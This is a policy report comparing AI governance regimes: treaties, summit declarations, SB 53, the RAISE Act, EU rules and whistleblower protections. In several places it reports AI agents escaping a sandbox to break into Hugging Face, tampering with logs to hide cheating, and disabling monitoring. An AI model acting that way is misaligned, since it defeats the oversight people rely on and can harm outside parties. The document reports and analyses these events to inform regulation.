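The convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. Once that condition is met, it enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention is therefore not in force in December 2026. Even if four more states had ratified immediately after that count, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

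Fifteen of the 20 states are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately. China took no part in the drafting, so it could join only by invitation after the treaty takes effect, and every existing party would have to agree.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

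The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the first summit text in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. It is particularly concerned with cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of human control. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these dangers and develop risk-based policies, and they encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans. A smaller group without China also met AI companies to discuss government testing of new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

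Governments were most specific about catastrophic risk at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. The ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose "severe risks". A model might help people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out risk thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit.

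Sixteen companies made promises of their own at Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it would keep risks below them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
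- publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

China did not sign either the leaders' declaration or the ministers' statement at Seoul, but the Chinese company Zhipu.ai was among the sixteen.

The priorities changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), focuses on wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding the concentration of market power. Participants praised the earlier summits' work on safety and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement contains no thresholds and does not mention catastrophe. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately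 address national security.

In February 2026, 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund backed the New Delhi declaration, according to the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly to describe platforms for sharing tools and advice. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "human rights", so supporters of both approaches had reason to be disappointed. The Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

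| | Convention | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| China | Not signed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Not signed | Yes | Ministers' statement only | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Ratified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unsurprisingly, more countries signed as the texts required less. The hosts also had different aims. Britain had organised its summit around safety, while India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped to help middle powers shape a technology dominated by a few American and Chinese companies. But the declarations are a poor measure of how worried governments were, since the EU's duties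 for models with systemic risk took effect between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

### The two kinds of agreement side by side

| | Framework Convention | Seoul commitments and summit declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Council of Europe members, with the EU and other states | Governments at each summit; Britain and South Korea announced the company promises |
| What triggers a duty | An AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | For companies, a frontier model, with stricter steps once its risks reach a threshold |
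| Who owes the duty | The state, to the other parties | The company, as a public promise |
| What an individual can demand | Reasons, a complaint and procedural safeguards, once national law provides them | Nothing |
| What happens on breach | Discussion and recommendations among the parties | Criticism |

The Council of Europe notes that 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in developing the convention, but they had less influence than that number suggests. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the negotiators had moved the drafting, at American insistence, into a group open only to states that might sign.

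The convention also has no court of its own. Each state must give an independent body the power and resources to oversee compliance at home, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they have to negotiate. A state can leave on a little over three months' notice.

In one of its three headings, the Seoul text also describes companies as "accountable" for developing AI safely, but the duty under that heading is to set up internal procedures and assign staff and resources. Like the White House commitment, the text therefore does not meet Kun's definition of accountability.

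### A wrongful decision by a public agency

Suppose the disabled woman whose home-care claim an algorithm refused lives in a country where the convention is in force. The agency is a public authority, so the private-company option does not matter. Her government must ensure that she can learn enough to contest the decision. That includes learning that the agency counted her absent daughter as a carer, if this affected the result. She must also be able to take her complaint to an authority with the power to deal with it.

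A woman refused home care would still need a national law that gives her a remedy, because the convention requires states to provide remedies but gives her no claim before an international court. Her government could also dispute what it must provide. States must provide remedies only for violations of human rights, only where their other international obligations already require them, and in a way that fits their own legal systems. A refusal of home care may break a national welfare statute without violating a human right.

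The position would be worse in the United States, even if it ratified the convention. The convention lets a federal state limit its obligations to those its constitution allows the central government to assume. In areas that belong to the states, the federal government might only have to inform them of the convention's provisions and encourage them to act. Michigan's fraud software was a state system, so the convention might not have covered it.

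The summit declarations would not help her, because they created no procedure for remedying harm. The Bletchley governments recognised that fairness, accountability and human oversight matter in areas such as housing and health, and the Seoul ministers encouraged developers to "remedy adverse impacts". The ministers mentioned automated welfare procedures mainly as a way to make public services more efficient.

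### A dangerous capability found before release

If a company found that an unreleased model could guide people with basic technical training through making a biological weapon, the convention's exemption for research would probably apply as long as the model stayed in a sealed test. The July break-in would be a stronger case for the exception to that exemption, because the test reached real computers that may have held private data.

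As the release approaches, the state has to address the danger, but it can choose how because the developer is a private company. It could require a licence, rely on the company's own framework or issue guidance. If the government treats the model as a national security matter, it may not have to apply the convention. The US government cited national security for its order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

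Despite the research exemption, parties must, as appropriate, exchange information about AI that could seriously affect human rights, including risks discovered in research. A government that learned of the capability should therefore consider warning others. But the convention does not require the company to tell its government, so this duty is useful only if a national law or the company's own policy requires that disclosure.

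The Seoul commitments fit this case much better. A company that signed them should already have a threshold for biological weapons. It must compare the model with that threshold, add safeguards, and keep the model off the market if the safeguards are inadequate. If some details are too sensitive to publish, it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. OpenAI followed roughly this sequence with Astra.

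But the company makes all of those judgments itself and can rewrite its framework. The Seoul text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic changed its policy this way in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. A critic could argue that this abandoned the central Seoul promise, and Anthropic could answer that its new policy meets the commitments in a different way, but nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

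### Binding exemptions or specific promises

The EU's data-protection supervisor complained in March 2024 that the draft convention was too general and largely declarative. Civil-society groups objected above all to the choice it gave states over how to cover private companies, and to the exemption for national security. Both objections are sound, because companies build nearly all frontier models and security agencies use AI for surveillance and border control. In those areas a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, and secrecy makes it hard to challenge.

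The argument for the exemptions is that governments would not have signed without them, and even with them the United States has not ratified the convention. A general treaty can also have more effect later. The parties can add more specific agreements, as countries did after the 1992 framework convention on climate change, and judges can use a vague treaty to interpret a stronger one. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights drew on provisions that Turkey had not accepted in another European treaty. A claimant could similarly cite the AI convention to help interpret her enforceable right to a fair hearing.

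The main objection to the Seoul commitments is that a company under commercial pressure can ignore them when they matter most. An early example followed the Bletchley summit, where four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Anthropic and OpenAI did let the British and American institutes test models before release later that year, so the promise took effect, but slowly.

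Voluntary promises have one advantage over the convention in specifying what to do with a particular model. Even an outsider with no power to punish a company can compare its conduct with its published threshold. It is much harder to judge whether a state has taken "appropriate" measures to promote reliability. The best arrangement would be a legal duty as specific as the Seoul text.

### Whether conduct changed

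The number of published safety frameworks is the clearest evidence that the Seoul summit had an effect. METR's *Common Elements* at first found that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had detailed policies of the kind the commitments describe. All three had published a first version before the summit began, so those policies can't be attributed to it. By December 2025 the number of developers with such policies had risen to twelve. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, within days of the deadline, which strongly suggests that the commitments prompted them. But several of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, were still not among the twelve.

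A published framework does not prove that a company's models became safer. OpenAI had one for more than two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The frameworks have mattered more as a model for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one. The Seoul summit is only partly responsible for this influence, since the first frameworks predate it, but it turned a practice of three companies into something governments could expect from the whole industry.

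The governments did less well at keeping their own promises. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented Seoul as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contained any such thresholds. Bletchley's more lasting results were scientific: an international report on AI safety, which the governments at Seoul welcomed, and cooperation between the new government testing institutes.

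The convention has had little time to change anything. The EU had already adopted the AI Act when the convention opened for signature and is using it to meet its obligations on private companies, so ratification gave those companies no new duties. There is better evidence of the convention's influence in Switzerland, where the government decided in February 2025 to ratify it and ordered a draft of the necessary legal changes, due by the end of 2026. These changes cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, and would apply mainly to public authorities, where the convention is strongest.

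## Transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection

California now legally requires the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, and New York will too from January 2027. Both states' laws also require developers to report certain accidents, and California protects some employees who report dangers. Lawyers and safety researchers agree on these measures more than on almost anything else in AI policy, because both groups need information that only the developer has.

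A family suing over an AI agent's attack on a hospital would need the developer's logs, test results and internal messages to prove fault. A safety researcher needs much of the same material to estimate how often accidents happen, and incomplete figures can badly distort that estimate. California alleges that OpenAI made public only 27 of its 80 incidents, Xinhua reported. If, hypothetically, one incident in 100 injured somebody, an analyst who had only the public cases would expect 0.27 injuries instead of 0.8.

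### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table shows what a large developer must disclose.

| What the developer discloses | Who receives it | When |
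|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | At all times, with reasons for any major change within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
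| Any critical safety incident | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovering it |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the company chooses the thresholds itself. The company must follow the framework it publishes. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

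Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns that in less than 20 minutes, so the fine is a weak deterrent. A public finding that the company broke a safety law might deter it more.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
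- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Most near misses therefore go unreported, although they are the best available data on possible future accidents.

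### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to narrow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

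New York's RAISE Act now requires the same frameworks and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is the deadline for disclosing incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White give as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A faster report will contain less, because a company may need weeks to work out what an agent did, but it gives officials a chance to warn other possible victims.

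New York is also building a more permanent regulator. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will register developers, charge them fees, issue regulations and publish annual reports on AI safety risks. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

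Illinois went further in checking what companies disclose. Its Senate Bill 315 is the first U.S. law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### The European rules

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly. The definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anybody.

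Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this into deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
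- fifteen days for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights.

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta, which refused to sign the code, must still report under Article 55, but without fixed deadlines. Signatories also give the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model, and publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

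Article 73 separately requires makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths, widespread breaches and infrastructure failures. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, this duty probably cannot take effect before 2 December 2027.

### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company uses an AI agent built on a frontier model to look for flaws in the company's software. The agent leaves the company's network and disables a hospital's admissions system. An ambulance has to drive to another hospital, and its patient dies. The model's developer traces the attack to its model the same day. The table shows what would follow if this happened in San Francisco, New York or Paris.

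| | What the regulator learns | What the public learns | What the family learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The basic facts, by 16 March | An anonymised summary, probably in 2028 | Nothing directly |
| New York | The basic facts, by about 4 March | Whatever the new office includes in its annual report | Nothing directly |
| European Union | A first report by 3 March if the disruption is irreversible, otherwise by 6 March, then regular updates | Nothing by a fixed date | Nothing directly |

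None of these laws requires the developer to tell the family that its model was involved. They may find out from the hospital or a journalist, and can then sue and ask a court to order the developer to produce its records. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but SB 53 leaves people's other legal rights intact.

If the agent had only copied patients' medical records, California would probably receive no report, because nobody died or was injured. New York would probably not receive one either, since it borrowed key definitions from California. A developer that had signed the EU code would have to report within five days. The patients would most likely hear from the hospital, because data-breach laws require hacked organisations to notify the people whose data they held.

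### Protection for staff who speak out

A reporting duty works only if the company admits that something reportable has happened. Employees may know that it has, but they can lose their jobs for saying so. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later testified to the Senate, refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the condition, and a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated.

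The table compares three responses, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who works for the company, including contractors, trainees and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
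| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches of EU law | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could expose AI technology to theft, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with power to act | The company, public authorities and sometimes the public | Managers, regulators, the US attorney general and Congress |

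California law gives strong protection to the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

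But few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for safety might be the first to see a danger and still not qualify. An older California law protects all employees who report violations of the law, including SB 53, but an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law has much weaker protection. New York's general whistleblower law is broader on this point because it covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

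The EU whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A worker can report to the authorities without first reporting internally, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. The directive covers only breaches of law, but this limit matters less for frontier models now that failing to reduce systemic risk is itself a breach. The United States still has a gap in protection for workers who report dangers that break no law. Grassley's bill would close most of that gap and let workers who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay.

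SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. The OpenAI employee who told TIME about earlier incidents gave the public useful information, but therefore could not have relied on SB 53 for protection.

### What the rules produced in 2026

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53 and that the state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this was because nobody had died or suffered an injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

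The second reason is weaker than the first. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Painter later told the Senate that the agents had interfered with logs to hide their cheating, which looks like the deception SB 53 describes. But OpenAI would have had to report this deception only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

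Another possible case followed in October. According to Boone, California's complaint notes that OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If they did so deceptively, outside a test, SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report it to the state. The public cannot check whether OpenAI did, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will not publish anonymised annual summaries until 2027, so nobody outside government can yet say how many reports it has received.

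The clearest dispute over compliance concerns the published frameworks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI assessed these models under its *Preparedness Framework*, but according to the Midas Project, that document does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

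If the Midas Project is right, three violations could cost OpenAI up to $3 million. The case also shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow rules they write themselves, because a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

State prosecutors have obtained more information by using older powers. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI and told it to preserve its records of the break-in, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September, California served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. California's November lawsuit relies on older laws that let a judge order changes in how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

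OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents that broke only into OpenAI's own systems or switched off its monitors, even though such conduct could be the earliest sign of a larger problem.

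Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are still proposals, but they go well beyond disclosure. The state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing throughout development, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

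Supporters of SB 53 can say that this is how the law was meant to work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules. The 2026 incidents did prompt better proposals, but much of the evidence came from victims, voluntary statements and investigators. *Trust but Verify* itself says that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

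### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that relies instead on suing states and cutting their federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

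In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

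The draft would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with similar federal duties. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its $500 million revenue threshold, and state attorneys general could still enforce the rules. Penalties would be much higher, at up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost a company $30 million. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation.

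This draft would affect the two approaches differently. Colorado's rules on notice, explanations and human review would probably survive, because they concern how organisations use AI to make decisions about people. But states would lose the power to regulate the stage at which safety researchers most want rules. California, for example, could not adopt its proposed cap on AI systems that design their successors until the three years were over.

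Trahan's office argued that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, preventing states from responding to new harms. His objection looks stronger after the July break-in, which showed within weeks of the draft's release that SB 53, the law on which the draft is modeled, had missed an important kind of incident. The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also fairly weak here, since California and New York now require nearly identical documents. Both states also let officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting (Davis Polk notes this for New York), so Congress could create one national reporting system without forbidding states to do more.

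### Secrecy, small harms and remedies

People who agree that companies should report accidents still disagree about who should read the reports. Companies may report more frankly if the reports are confidential, and confidentiality keeps details of security flaws away from attackers. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking the company's account, and it hides evidence from people who may have a legal claim against the company.

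American aviation separates learning about safety problems from assigning legal blame. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. An independent board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but people suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence. AI developers could report near misses in confidence and publish an account whenever an outsider is harmed. AI does not yet have an independent investigator, and this system would work less well without one.

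People also disagree about which harms should be reported. Michigan's software falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. SB 53 would not require a report even if a frontier model did the same, but the EU could treat it as a serious incident. Safety researchers reasonably worry that a regulator with a small staff would miss a warning about a pathogen among thousands of complaints about refused benefits. Sending the two kinds of report to different offices, as the EU already does, would solve most of that problem.

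The hardest disagreement is over whether disclosure without a remedy counts as accountability. SB 53 partly meets Kun's definition, since the attorney general can penalise a developer that hides an incident or ignores its own framework. But a developer that followed its framework and reported a death on time would owe nothing under the act. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions before it passed. New York's act does not let injured people sue under it either.

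Defenders can answer that disclosure makes other remedies easier to use. If a developer's public framework promises to keep certain safeguards on, a lawyer in a negligence case can quote that promise against the developer. But this doesn't help a family who never learn that an AI model was involved in a relative's death. Legislators could fix this by following the example of data-breach laws and requiring developers to notify both the state and the people their models have injured.

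## What studies show about legal training and views of risk

Lawyers may reason differently from safety researchers because law school changed how they think, or because people who already care about rights and remedies are more likely to apply. The hand-picked witnesses at the Senate hearing could not show which explanation is right. A better study would ask people the same questions before and after legal training, and also ask similar people who studied something else.

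Suppose researchers described the refused home-care claim and the dangerous unreleased model to 1,000 new law students and 1,000 new engineering students, then asked each student to choose between a right to sue and compulsory testing. In this invented example, 55% of the law students and 40% of the engineering students choose the right to sue. Three years later, the figures are 65% and 40%. The gap was already 15 points before classes began, so training can explain at most the 10 points added since. Summer jobs at law firms might account for some of that increase, so assigning students to courses at random would be a better test.

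None of the studies discussed below separates the effect of legal training on views of AI policy from the effect of who chooses to study law, and the surveys don't break down the views of AI researchers or policy staff by field of study. The closest evidence is about jurors, judges, law students and legal academics, and most of it concerns ordinary accidents or future generations.

Outside AI, Yale Law School created a nearly ideal experiment by assigning first-year students to teachers at random. The economists Raymond Fisman and Shachar Kariv and the law professor Daniel Markovits compared students whose teachers had a background in economics with those whose teachers came from the humanities. When the students later divided money between themselves and others, those with the economics teachers cared more about maximizing the total. Legal education can therefore change how people weigh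 outcomes, but the direction depends on the teacher. The experiment did not compare law students with anyone else.

### Jurors and law students on deterrence

Economists who study law think punitive damages should depend on how often a wrongdoer escapes paying. If a company pays for only 1 in 100 of the $200,000 injuries it causes, a court should charge it $20 million for that injury, of which $19.8 million would be punitive. If it pays for 1 in 5, the total for each should be $1 million, of which $800,000 would be punitive. Weil likewise divides by a probability to calculate near-miss awards.

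In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) tested whether ordinary people reason this way. They asked 699 jury-eligible residents of Phoenix, Arizona, to judge three injury cases. In one, a five-year-old had swallowed allergy pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof. Compensation was always $200,000, but the participants learned that companies pay in 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such cases.

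The typical punitive award was about $890,000 when the probability of detection was 1 in 100 and $1.01 million when it was 1 in 5. By the economists' formula, the first award should have been about 25 times the second. It was slightly smaller, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers then questioned 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, which teaches deterrence theory in its required first-year courses. In one question, a jury had awarded punitive damages against a grotesquely reckless employer. The judge cancelled the award because the injured worker was certain to sue and receive compensation, so the employer could not have escaped paying. The theory supports the judge, but 84.5% of the students disagreed with him. In the other question, 75% disagreed with a tax authority that wanted higher penalties in Utah than in California because it had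 fewer agents in Utah.

Most of these students knew the theory but still rejected its results, which suggests that a year of training has a limited effect on students' views. But the researchers did not question them before law school. If 95% of new students would have sided against the judge, the courses changed quite a few minds. The tax question also involves treating people in two states unequally, which someone could oppose while accepting the theory in general.

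Exxon paid for the Phoenix study, though not the Chicago one, while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research that Exxon had partly funded.

Schkade and colleagues also describe earlier experiments, by the psychologist Jonathan Baron and others, in which judges took part. In one experiment, participants set a company's penalty in two cases. A larger penalty would push the company to make a safer vaccine in the first case, and would drive it out of the market in the second, leaving only less safe products. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases. In another experiment, participants, including judges and legislators, preferred to make companies clean up their own waste even if it threatened nobody and the same money could have gone toward cleaning up far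 more dangerous waste from a company that no longer existed.

A preference for making the responsible party pay is central to the accountability-centred approach, and people without legal training seem to share it. Law school may teach lawyers how to act on that preference more than it creates the preference.

### Companies that put a price on lives

For *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people versions of a car accident case to study how jurors respond when they learn that a company has weighed deaths against costs. In the case, the manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $4 million per life, on a different electrical system, but it kept the old design. The court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The table combines these results with those of a smaller follow-up,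 using figures from Viscusi (2015), *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the US road-safety agency then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Made an analysis but did not use it (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
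| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that put the highest value on a life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the hostility was unsurprising after the scandal over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer at a cost of $11 per car.

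The jurors may partly have been punishing companies for knowing about the danger rather than for doing a cost-benefit analysis. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The company that made no analysis did not believe the danger was significant, whereas the others had calculated that people would die. That doesn't explain why the award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million when the company valued lives more highly. The jurors may also have been right that the car should have had the precaution. At the $10 million per life that US agencies now commonly use, a $4 million precaution is well worth buying.

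These results matter for frontier AI because California and the EU now require developers to assess catastrophic risks in writing. A developer that wrote down an expected number of deaths and released its model anyway might have to pay more in damages than a careless rival that never made an estimate. Viscusi recommends letting companies use a sound risk analysis in their defence while forbidding claimants to use it as evidence against them. This would encourage honest estimates, but it could also keep victims from using some of the best evidence of what the company knew.

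### How judges compare with jurors

The available evidence counts against the idea that legal training makes people reject trade-offs between lives and money. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens and were less inclined to think that a company must remove every danger whatever the cost.

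That comparison still cannot isolate the effect of law school, because judges are usually older and better educated than the average juror and have seen many more accident cases. Researchers also dispute how much better judges are. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie as a failed attempt to use social science to justify reform.

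Viscusi (1999) tested almost 100 judges and found that they avoided many of the mistakes that jurors make. But they sometimes misapplied negligence rules and showed hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. Their errors were especially serious for unlikely events with very large losses, the kind a judge would have to assess in a case about catastrophic AI risk. Viscusi suggests that judges get expert help from risk analysts.

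### Legal academics on people not yet born

A person focused entirely on identifiable victims might care little about people who do not exist yet. The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics about this and asked more than 1,000 American adults similar questions, as they describe in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects various groups and how much it should.

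Both the academics and the general public wanted the law to protect people in the far future roughly two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. Among the academics, the type of legal training made little difference. About 74.5% of the academics agreed that there are feasible and predictable legal ways to influence the world more than 100 years from now, and 40.9% agreed for more than 1,000 years.

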